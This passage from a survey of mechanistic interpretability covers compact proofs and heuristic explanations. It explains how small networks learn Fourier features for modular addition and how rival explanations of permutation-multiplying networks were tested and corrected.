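Asking how much checking an explanation saves reveals steps that only look explained. "The MLP doubles the angle" correctly describes the layer's result, but without the integral, the only way to check it is to run all the inputs. Completeness, a more common test, would miss this. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain in *Evaluating Explanations*, researchers call a circuit complete if it and the whole network behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. A circuit that contains the MLP as a single block could pass without anyone knowing how the MLP works. Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations, as they later did for networks that multiply permutations.

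A loose bound, however, does not refute an explanation. The numerical integration account is accurate to within 5%, but the best proven bound on its error is 48%. The missing piece is a proof that the small errors cancel, which has little to do with whether the neurons integrate. Telling a poor explanation from a weak proof also requires looking for inputs on which the explanation fails.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) did this for language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied the simplified stand-ins that researchers train to make a layer's activations readable, and asked how much a stand-in can differ from the real layer when words are swapped for synonyms. In later layers of GPT-2, both the guaranteed maximum error and the largest error they actually found were higher, so the higher guaranteed maximum reflects a worse explanation rather than a loose proof.

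The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the proofs about the largest number, considers proof the wrong goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) calls proof "too strict" because it has to rule out every accidental interaction between parts. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which assume that there is no further structure unless someone points it out. For example, one can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. For the networks that find the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Unlike a proof, however, it doesn't guarantee the result, because the estimate may be wrong if someone has overlooked a relevant pattern.

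ARC scores such explanations by their total surprise in bits, which is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once one has it. One example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, the output is a separate coincidence for each of the 256 possible inputs, which totals 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times out of four on random inputs, takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. Unlike a proof's length and tightness, the two parts of this score are in the same unit, so they can be added.

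Neither measure requires a person to understand anything. The length of a compact proof counts the time needed to check it but not the time needed to find it, and the proof may contain long strings of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. For someone who wants to know how a network adds, compression is useful evidence of understanding but cannot replace it.

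Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat compression as one of several criteria from the philosophy of science. To count at all, an explanation must make testable predictions and trace a causal chain through real parts of the network. Among explanations that do, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that were not available when someone proposed the explanation) and being hard to vary (changing a detail would spoil the fit). They also value explanations that cover many phenomena at once or appeal to general laws. They find compact proofs promising because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity, but rate them only moderately on appeal to general laws.

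By these criteria, the numerical integration explanation is better than its loose bounds suggest. It is hard to vary, because any other multiple of the input phase would produce a wave that peaks in the wrong place. The evidence for its fruitfulness is more mixed. Yip and colleagues noticed the doubled phases in the main network before they had the integral, so the explanation did not predict them there. In the 150 other networks, the pattern was common but far from universal.

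### Attempts at larger networks

Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) names writing each proof by hand as the main obstacle to scaling. The paper proposes building proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in all layers with one shared set of features. The verifier starts from the crosscoder's description and bounds its error layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the most the layer could amplify it, then adds the error the layer introduces.

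The test model has 33 million weights and writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because a ReLU's output for a sum of features is generally not the sum of its outputs for each feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total at a typical neuron. Training to reduce these overlaps raised this share to 80% but made the crosscoder's descriptions about 20% less accurate. This brings the method closer to a useful proof, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* still does not predict informative bounds for a whole model.

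Ladner and Althoff have formal guarantees for parts of real language models, but they too had to treat each layer separately because their verifiers cannot yet handle a full model. Their guarantees are also local, covering only variations of given sentences.

Even tiny networks are hard to understand completely by a strict definition. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. The largest network that ARC more or less understands in this sense has 32 weights. In another with 432 weights, the researchers identified what several neurons compute and built a more accurate network by hand on the same idea, but could not match most of the trained neurons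 to it. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs.

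## Why training selects a few frequencies in two-layer networks

Theorists have also tried to derive the weights from the task and the training procedure, rather than recover an algorithm from a trained network. A successful derivation supports the Fourier account because it explains details that someone looking for waves might not have thought to check. It also makes the waves less surprising, so we learn less from finding them in another network.

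### Weights from a formula

Gromov wrote down weights for a two-layer network that squares each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has one frequency k, with ω = 2πk/p, and three phases. Its weight for the first number, a, is cos(ωa + φ₁), its weight for the second, b, is cos(ωb + φ₂), and its weight to candidate answer c is cos(ωc + φ₃).

1. The neuron adds its two input weights and squares the sum, which gives a constant and four waves:
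 1 + ½cos(2ωa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2ωb + 2φ₂) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂) + cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂)
2. The network multiplies this by cos(ωc + φ₃). Because cos x cos y = ½cos(x − y) + ½cos(x + y), the five terms become nine waves.
3. Setting φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ removes the phase from one of the nine, ½cos(ω(a + b − c)).
4. The network adds up many neurons of the same frequency, with φ₁ and φ₂ random. A wave that still contains a random phase is as often positive as negative, so it averages out.

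These are the nine waves after step 3:

| Term after squaring | Waves after multiplying by the output weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | cos(ωc + φ₁ + φ₂) |
| ½cos(2ωa + 2φ₁) | ¼cos(ω(2a − c) + φ₁ − φ₂) and ¼cos(ω(2a + c) + 3φ₁ + φ₂) |
| ½cos(2ωb + 2φ₂) | ¼cos(ω(2b − c) − φ₁ + φ₂) and ¼cos(ω(2b + c) + φ₁ + 3φ₂) |
| cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂) | ½cos(ω(a − b − c) − 2φ₂) and ½cos(ω(a − b + c) + 2φ₁) |
| cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) | ½cos(ω(a + b − c)) and ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + 2φ₁ + 2φ₂) |

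Averaging leaves only the wave that peaks at the right answer. If the network does this for all 48 frequencies of p = 97, the right answer scores 24 and every wrong answer scores −¼.

Gromov's trained networks came close to these weights under plain gradient descent, without the weight decay that Nanda and colleagues' transformer needed. Gromov also measured φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ in the trained neurons and found that it clustered strongly around zero, as the formula requires. This partly answers Yip and colleagues' objection, which concerned the evidence from dominant frequencies. A test that replaced the trained weights with the formula's was still missing.

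*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* tested ReLU networks with p = 97 by replacing every weight with a perfect cosine that had the trained frequency and phase. The network then got 99.96% of unseen pairs right, compared with 99.98% before. This is good evidence that the frequencies and phases encode the solution, though the logits can change without affecting accuracy.

The input weights of these networks look more like square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than like the cosines in the formula. Square waves also work slightly better with ReLU. In networks built from scratch with 128 neurons, they gave 79.7% accuracy, against 74.8% for cosines.

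### The largest margin

Gromov's formula shows that waves can solve the task, but training might still produce a different solution. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) give an example of weights that fit every pair without any Fourier sparsity. They prove that such weights do not have the largest possible margin. This standard measure is the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong answer, across all pairs, for a fixed total size of the weights.

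Their argument starts with a single neuron. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, its contribution to the lead is a sum over frequencies. If the phases match, each frequency contributes the product of three heights, one for each of the neuron's three lists of weights. The sum of the squared heights is fixed. If four frequencies share this total equally, every height is half as large, every product is an eighth as large, and the four products together give half of what a single frequency would give. So the neuron that contributes most to the lead has only one frequency, and its phases satisfy Gromov's rule.

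The same reasoning does not imply that the whole network is sparse. The best network uses every frequency at least once, because this keeps the score of every wrong answer equally far below that of the right one.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. It applies to squaring networks that have at least 4(p − 1) neurons and train on every pair, and it describes the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. It also replaces ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the cubes of the neurons' sizes. A squaring neuron's output also grows with the cube of its size, so dividing a wave among several neurons leaves this penalty unchanged, whereas ordinary weight decay would favour a few large neurons.

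When Morwani and colleagues trained networks that met these conditions, almost all of each neuron's energy was in one frequency, and all frequencies were present across the network. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency held around 90% of a neuron's energy. The theorem is therefore a good approximation outside its assumptions, at least for single neurons.

### Competition within a neuron

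A margin argument says where training should end, but not how it gets there. He and colleagues follow the weights from the start. A neuron's random initial weights contain every frequency. In their networks both numbers go through the same input weights, so each frequency has one input phase φ and one output phase ψ, and the phase rule becomes ψ = 2φ. This is the doubling that Yip and colleagues found in transformers. Write α for a frequency's height in the input weights, β for its height in the output weights and D for the mismatch 2φ − ψ. As long as all weights are small, a squaring network changes at the rates

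dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

and D moves towards zero. No other frequency or neuron appears in these equations, so each frequency grows by itself. Since the rates depend on products of heights, a small head start turns into a huge one. Take two frequencies whose phases already match, with α² = 2β² for both, and let one start 20% higher than the other. By these equations, the higher one becomes infinite when the lower one has grown only sixfold. In reality the approximation breaks down earlier, but by then the neuron has practically one frequency.

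He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its initial height and mismatch. They prove that if all heights start out equal, the frequency with the smallest initial mismatch very probably wins. With ReLU, weaker waves also appear at three and five times the winning frequency. A square wave contains these frequencies too, so the result fits the shapes in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*.

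One neuron's output still doesn't reliably indicate the answer, because it also contains the unwanted waves from the table. He et al. describe the sum over neurons as a majority vote in which these errors mostly cancel. When φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, however, the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c also lose their phases, so they remain in the sum at half the height of the correct wave. For 3 + 8, the network scores 11 highest, with peaks half as high at 6 and 16. Larger weights can increase the correct answer's lead as much as necessary.

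For their vote to work well, the neurons need varied frequencies and phases. With p = 23, a network of 128 neurons built from the formula had a loss of 1.64 with one frequency and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing (3.14).

He and colleagues also took a network trained with ReLU and replaced the ReLU with other activation functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to about 4%, which is chance level, with x and x³. Like tanh near zero, x and x³ cannot produce the product of two waves, so the result supports the proposed mechanism more directly than a plot of the weights could.

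### Where the waves come from, and what weight decay removes

He and colleagues start by splitting the weights into waves, which assumes that waves are the right components to study. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data. For a fixed *a*, each *b* has the answer *b* + *a*, so that row of the addition table is the list of *b* values shifted by *a* places. When the weights are small, the data influence training mainly through these shifts. Since a shift changes only a wave's phase, each frequency can grow independently of the others.

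Weight decay then acts as a threshold. It shrinks every neuron, and a neuron survives only if one of its frequencies takes off soon enough. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* tested this on 80% of the pairs, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | fits all training labels, 0% on unseen pairs |
| 0.0001 | fits all training labels, nearly 100% on unseen pairs |
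| 0.0005 | generalises and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | does not learn |

Most neurons shrank to almost zero, and those that grew were highly sparse. When He and colleagues withheld a quarter of the pairs, they saw that weight decay also pruned within neurons, removing the noise that memorisation had left around each neuron's leading frequency.

None of this explains why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of 56 frequencies, or Rangamani's recurrent network six. The theories predict one frequency per neuron but all frequencies in the network. Weight decay alone doesn't account for the small number either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* used a weight decay of 1, as in the transformer, yet the dominant frequencies of its 256 neurons were spread roughly evenly over all 48 frequencies. The embedding may make the difference. In these two-layer networks,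 each neuron has its own weight for every number, whereas the transformer's neurons all read from one shared embedding. Each additional frequency takes up room in that embedding, and weight decay penalizes it. This explanation is a guess, because none of these theorems covers a shared embedding.

### A neuron that learns no wave

Even the claim about single neurons has exceptions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on all pairs without weight decay. Such a network cannot solve the task, and Memana constructs initial weights from which training does not settle on a single frequency.

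The neuron responds only to the pair (0, 0), and its output weight lowers the score of the right answer, 0. Training therefore reduces the neuron's response to zero, after which it outputs zero for every pair and its weights stop changing. Each of its three lists of weights has one value for the number 0 and another for every other number. Such a spike has a flat spectrum, so with p = 97 each of the 48 frequencies holds about 2% of the energy. In an appendix drafted by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, a neuron with a different start stays active and memorises one entry of the table, and its spectrum is also flat.

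Random starting weights can produce these cases with a probability above zero, which refutes a claim about almost all starts. The silent neuron is extremely unlikely, though, because responding to only one pair requires 96 of the 97 weights in one of the input lists to be negative. For ordinary random weights, the chance of that is below one in 10²⁴. The counterexample therefore limits what theorists can prove about ReLU but gives little reason to expect exceptions in practice. It also depends on ReLU being exactly zero for all negative inputs, whereas a squaring neuron outputs zero only when its input is zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, under an idealised form of training on the full table, every neuron in a squaring network almost surely ends up with one frequency.

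### Structure without the behaviour

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* separates the presence of waves from the ability to add. It trained networks on 30% of the pairs and gave up to 30% of those pairs wrong labels. It then rebuilt each network from one frequency and three phases per neuron, using square waves for the input weights, cosines for the output weights, and equal heights throughout. The accuracies on unseen pairs are averages over 15 runs:

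| Wrong labels | Trained network | Rebuilt from the final weights | Rebuilt from the weights at memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

At memorisation, when the networks first fitted 99% of their training labels, they got at most 0.1% of unseen pairs right.

The derivation from shifts helps explain why the waves persist when many labels are wrong. Random labels push the weights in no consistent direction, so replacing 30% of the labels with random ones weakens the average push towards waves by only 30%, according to *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. The network can memorise the wrong labels and still learn the right frequencies and phases.

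The noisiest network does worse than guessing, even though those frequencies and phases alone would suggest that it can add. A Fourier pattern in the weights, even one with the right phase relations, is therefore no evidence of what a network does until someone tests the network itself. The equal heights also contributed to the rebuilt networks' accuracy. When the rebuilt networks kept the trained heights and offsets instead, the versions from the point of memorisation scored only 37% to 63%. Training had produced the components of the algorithm by then, but not yet in proportions that work.

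The recipe can also fail on a network that works. Networks with tanh instead of ReLU got 99.6% of unseen pairs right, but their rebuilt versions got only 0.8% right. The tanh networks' phases follow Gromov's rule, except that many are off by half a turn. The recipe tests for one particular algorithm, so a low score may mean only that the network uses a variant.

### How far the explanation reaches

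The introduction left open whether waves appear because of the task's symmetry or because training favours compact solutions. *Grokking vs. Learning* provides some evidence on compactness. It changed only the scale of the initial weights to produce networks that grokked addition modulo 113 and networks that learned it steadily. Their neurons were about equally concentrated, with mean participation ratios of 0.43 and 0.53. On the version of the ratio used, a neuron with one frequency scores roughly ½. Yet some of the networks that learned steadily could lose far more of their weights than the grokked ones and keep their accuracy. The most extreme lost 5% of its accuracy when 95% of its weights were deleted, and its participation ratio was almost ten times lower. That network was close to not learning at all, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the most compressible solution need not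 have the cleanest waves.

The case for symmetry is stronger, because the theory based on it extends to other tasks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* applied the same derivation to XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, and found the frequency it had predicted. This is stronger evidence than another derivation of the waves in modular addition, which were already known. The theorem of He, Wang and colleagues covers every finite group, meaning any finite set with a reversible way of combining its members, and replaces waves with patterns that suit the group. Gromov's formula also solves a² + b² modulo p, which is addition after relabelling the inputs. Gromov's networks learned multiplication too, but Gromov had no formula for it. On a³ + ab² + b, the networks did not generalise even when trained on more than 90% of the table.

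When a task has no symmetry to supply the patterns, researchers have to know what to look for. *Grokking vs. Learning* also trained networks to tell ordered from disordered snapshots of a simulated magnet. The neurons in the final layer closely tracked the magnet's energy, but physicists already knew that energy mattered, and the researchers had chosen the training snapshots to make it the most useful feature. They saw no sign of the feature developing before the network generalised, unlike in modular addition.

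Competition between patterns is the part of the theory most likely to carry over to other tasks, because growth through products of weights in successive layers does not require the patterns to be waves. When a task has shift symmetry, the competing patterns are known in advance and do not interact. Without that symmetry, training may still select a few patterns, but these could be mixtures with no established name.

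## Networks that multiply permutations: three successive explanations

In modular addition, researchers can use the task's symmetry to work out which patterns to look for. Multiplying permutations also has a symmetry, but it is more complicated because the result depends on the order of the permutations. Three research teams studied nearly the same small network trained to multiply permutations, and each explained differently how it works.

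### Permutations, matrices and cosets

A permutation rearranges a row of objects. Three objects allow six permutations, which together make up S3:

| Permutation | ABC becomes | Move of a triangle | Sign | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | ABC | none | 1 | 2 |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | BAC | reflection | −1 | 0 |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | CBA | reflection | −1 | 0 |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | ACB | reflection | −1 | 0 |
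| Shift everything right | CAB | turn by 120° | 1 | −1 |
| Shift everything left | BCA | turn by 240° | 1 | −1 |

Combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 1 and 3 turns ABC into CAB, while the reverse order gives BCA. S3 is a group, which means that any two members combine to give a member, one member (the identity) changes nothing, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and the bracketing of longer combinations doesn't affect the result. The integers from 0 to p − 1 also form a group under addition modulo p, with 0 as the identity.

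A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The obvious representation of S3 uses 3 × 3 matrices that rearrange the coordinates of a vector, but it splits into smaller parts. Every permutation leaves a vector with three equal coordinates unchanged. In the plane perpendicular to that vector, the unit vectors along the three coordinate axes project to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the six permutations act as the triangle's rotations and reflections. This two-dimensional representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split further. The other two irreducible representations of S3 assign single numbers. One assigns 1 to every permutation, and the other assigns the permutation's sign, which is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

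Irreducible representations generalise Fourier frequencies. In modular addition, the matrix for the number n at frequency k is a rotation by 2πkn/p, and its entries are the cosine and sine of that angle, up to sign. Each frequency is one irreducible representation. Just as any list of p values is a sum of waves, any list of values attached to the members of a group is a sum of entries from the group's irreducible representations. S5, the group of the 120 permutations of five objects, has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

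Cosets are a different way to divide up a group. In S3, the permutations that leave the object in place 3 alone are the identity and the swap of places 1 and 2. These two form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Combining each of them with the same fixed permutation gives a coset. If the fixed permutation comes second, both members of the coset move the object in place 3 to the same place. If it comes first, both fill place 3 from the same place. Either way, the cosets divide the six permutations into three pairs.

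### The network as a multiplier of matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained an MLP to multiply two permutations from S5, x and y. The correct output is xy, which means applying y first and then x. The network has a separate embedding for each input, a layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and 120 logits, one for each permutation. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs, and it grokked.

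1. The embeddings turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of an irreducible representation ρ.
2. The ReLU layer multiplies the matrices, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. The output weights score each candidate z with the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

If z is the right answer, xyz⁻¹ is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. In S3, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong answers score 0 or −1, as in the table. In modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(ω(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

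The main network used two of the seven irreducible representations, the sign and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which is S5's counterpart of the triangle. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the loss fell by 70% when Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that the traces explained. Removing the standard representation's ρ(xy) from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (4.79). Removing the parts that correspond to ρ(x) and ρ(y) made no difference.

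These results establish which representations the network depends on. But, as with the Clock formula for modular addition, a good fit at the output is only weak evidence about the steps before it, here the matrix multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication only for the sign representation, where the "matrices" are single numbers s and t, each 1 or −1:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

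They expected the 4 × 4 matrices to work in a similar way.

Their main interest was universality. They trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, including modular addition, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and the permutations of six objects. Every network used irreducible representations, but the random starting weights affected which ones it learned, how many, and in what order. In 50 runs on S5, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds in a weak form, in which networks share a family of possible circuits, but not in a strong form, in which they would all learn the same ones. They had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but dimension did not reliably predict their choices. S5 has two four-dimensional irreducible representations,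 and the networks clearly preferred one of them.

### The network as a comparer of cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up with 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, the permutations of six objects. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron takes only a few distinct values, which match the cosets of some subgroup.

One example is a neuron that checks whether xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutation y first moves that object to an intermediate place, and x then moves whatever is in one particular place to place 1. The object ends up in place 1 only if those two places are the same. The neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value for x's place and subtracts the value for y's place, so the two cancel when the places match.

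A ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron fires, the object does not end up in place 1, and the output weights favour the permutations that put it elsewhere. Together, 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting place and destination, identify each of the 120 permutations. Some networks also used other subgroups, such as one with 20 members.

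More than 99.2% of the neurons concentrated at least partly on cosets. When Stander and colleagues removed the rest, accuracy was unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation. They think the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that xy and z share.

The resemblance is easy to see for the standard representation. Its trace is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus one, as the table for S3 shows. The trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹) is therefore the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus one. Each of these matches is a shared coset, so counting shared cosets ranks the candidates the same way as multiplying matrices and taking the trace. The logits therefore can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

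### Twenty-five neurons that fit together

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams were right about individual neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. Each neuron uses one irreducible representation and is also constant on cosets.

In the standard representation of S5, the five coordinate axes become five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, just as the three axes for S3 become the corners of a triangle. The matrix of a permutation only shuffles these vectors. Call them b₁ to b₅. Each neuron belongs to a pair, bᵢ and bⱼ, and all the neurons share one more vector, v. Up to scale, the weights are

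weight for x: bᵢ · ρ(x)v

weight for y: −v · ρ(y)bⱼ

weight to candidate z: −bᵢ · ρ(z)bⱼ

There are 25 pairs, and the circuit needs at least one neuron for each.

The matrices only shuffle the five vectors, so v matters only through its dot products with them. These dot products give places 1 to 5 the values h₁ to h₅. The neuron for bᵢ and bⱼ takes the value of the place whose object x moves to place i, subtracts the value of the place to which y moves the object in place j, and applies ReLU. When h₁ to h₅ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron for b₁ and b₅ is exactly the coset neuron described above. Its weight to z is −0.8 if z moves the object in place 5 to place 1, and 0.2 otherwise.

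Wu and colleagues prove that this circuit's score is highest at the correct product. Their argument, in terms of the five values, is as follows.

1. The inputs x and y only reorder the five values. The 25 activations therefore always have the same total, and the weight of 0.2 adds the same amount to every candidate's score.
2. The remaining −1 works as a penalty. Each z loses the activations of five neurons, one for each object it moves.
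3. If z = xy, the two intermediate places match in all five neurons, so none of them fires and z loses nothing.
4. For any other z, the five differences inside the ReLUs still add up to zero. If the values h₁ to h₅ are all different, some of these differences are not zero, so at least one is positive and z loses points.

With the values above, the right answer scores 8 and the best wrong one 6.

This score is not the trace. The same circuit for S3, with the values 1, 0 and −1, would give these scores:

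| x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Circuit's score | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (z is right) | 1.33 | 2 |
| Swap of places 1 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Swap of places 1 and 3 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Shift left or right | −0.67 | −1 |

The trace explains 80% of the variance in these scores, although the circuit never computes a trace.

The circuit also explains why the networks learn one four-dimensional representation more often than the other. The standard representation shuffles a set of five vectors, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set that the other representation shuffles has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100. Ranking the irreducible representations of S5 by the size of these sets gives the same order as ranking them by how often they appeared in the 50 runs of Chughtai and colleagues. This is good evidence for the circuit, because it accounts for data that another team collected for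 a different purpose.

### Guarantees for about half the networks

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with compact proofs of accuracy. The circuit's score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so an idealised network that follows the formulas exactly behaves the same way on every input pair, and a verifier needs to run it on only one pair. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised network's.

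Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair through the network. The mean guarantee was only 50.4%, because most of the remaining networks got a guarantee of zero or close to it. A proof built on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. That explanation doesn't specify which values the cosets get or how large the output weights are, so the verifier must assume the worst case for both. Wu and colleagues caution that this result doesn't refute the coset explanation, because some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

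On inspection, 55 of the 100 networks matched the circuit, and their mean guarantee was 91.7%. The others deviated in one or both of two ways:

- **The shared vector varies.** If v differs from neuron to neuron, the differences in step 4 need not add up to zero, and a wrong answer may escape the penalty. One pair no longer stands for all the others either. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on an inferior solution.
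- **Some pairs are missing.** If the network has no neuron for bᵢ and bⱼ, nothing penalises a candidate for wrongly moving the object in place j to place i. Wu and colleagues suspect that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as the ReLU layer approximates an integral in modular addition.

The deviating networks still get nearly every pair right, and nobody has fully explained how. They are more common among networks trained on some other groups, such as the even permutations of five objects, where 78 of 100 networks deviated.

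### Interventions that cannot tell the explanations apart

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset explanation by making changes to their networks whose effects it clearly predicts. Swapping the two embeddings should ruin accuracy, because x and y need different kinds of coset. Reversing the sign of one input should stop the values from cancelling, but reversing both should do no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would no longer need a partner. Random noise should do more damage if it raises the neurons' inputs on average than if it lowers them, because many neurons have to stay inactive.

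All these predictions came true. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the identity alone and the whole group, so the coset explanation cannot apply.

| Change | Accuracy, permutations of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
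| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change has the same kind of effect in both columns, though the sizes differ, partly because the addition networks were trained less.

When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. They considered this strange and counted it as evidence against matrix multiplication. But ReLU(u) is the sum of u/2 and |u|/2, and the contributions of u/2 cancel in the circuit of Wu and colleagues. Using |u| therefore roughly doubles the useful part of the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate. The |u|/2 part also contributes most of the useful signal in modular addition, so the improvement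 isn't evidence for or against cosets.

An intervention can refute an explanation if the explanation's prediction fails. A successful prediction supports the explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict something else, and for most of these tests the researchers were not considering a rival that did. Replacing weights with an explanation's exact formulas is a stricter test, because the formulas have to specify everything. When Wu and colleagues did this for the networks that matched their circuit, the loss fell in every network.

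### Two incomplete explanations

Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the circuits networks learn for this task, and Stander and colleagues wrote that they "completely reverse engineer" theirs. Both teams' central observations about single neurons hold up. But what they inferred from these observations about how the whole layer computes its answer was wrong, or at least went beyond their evidence. Variance explained and ablations did not reveal the problem.

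The conditions for reverse-engineering this network were nearly ideal. It has 128 neurons, the researchers could run every input, and mathematicians have studied these groups for more than a century. Stander and colleagues also knew the earlier explanation and set out to test it. They recommend treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until it has passed thorough tests, and that advice applies to their own explanation too. A published claim of complete reverse-engineering is best read as meaning that the explanation has passed the tests tried so far.

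The correction also weakens the case for universality. All 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S5 have the same kinds of feature, but only 55 clearly share the circuit. The evidence did not fully support the claim that every network runs one algorithm, even for a single group and architecture.

### Multiplication without inverses

All three explanations rely on inverses, which every member of a group has. Chughtai and colleagues left tasks without inverses to future work and wrote that representation theory had no equivalent for them. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) draws on mathematics that extends representation theory to such tasks. Chen, Hasan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11.

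The difficulty already appears modulo 15. Both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3. Neither 3 nor 12 has an inverse, and the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹) is undefined for z = 12. But the numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 (3, 6, 9 and 12) form a group under multiplication modulo 15. Its identity is 6; for example, 6 × 12 = 72, which has remainder 12. In this group, 3 is the inverse of 12, because 3 × 12 = 36, which has remainder 6. A network could therefore determine which group the product belongs to, then score the candidates in that group using inverses within it.

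Modulo 165, there are eight such groups, with between 1 and 80 members. Chen and colleagues sorted the embeddings by group, put each group in its natural order and applied a Fourier transform to each separately. In the largest group, 8 of 79 frequencies held 97.0% of the energy, a pattern they call stratified Fourier structure. Without the sorting, the spectrum was hard to interpret. One attention head followed the boundaries between the groups, which suggests it helps select the right group. However, a version without attention learned the task just as well and generalised sooner, so attention is not essential.

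The traces for the local groups explained between 71.2% and 99.4% of the variance in the logits. The fit was worst for the largest group and best for a group of two, which has only one logit difference to explain. Chen and colleagues call their evidence "only correlational" because they have not yet tried ablations or other interventions. They also do not explain how the MLP combines the two inputs, a step that Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out for permutations either.

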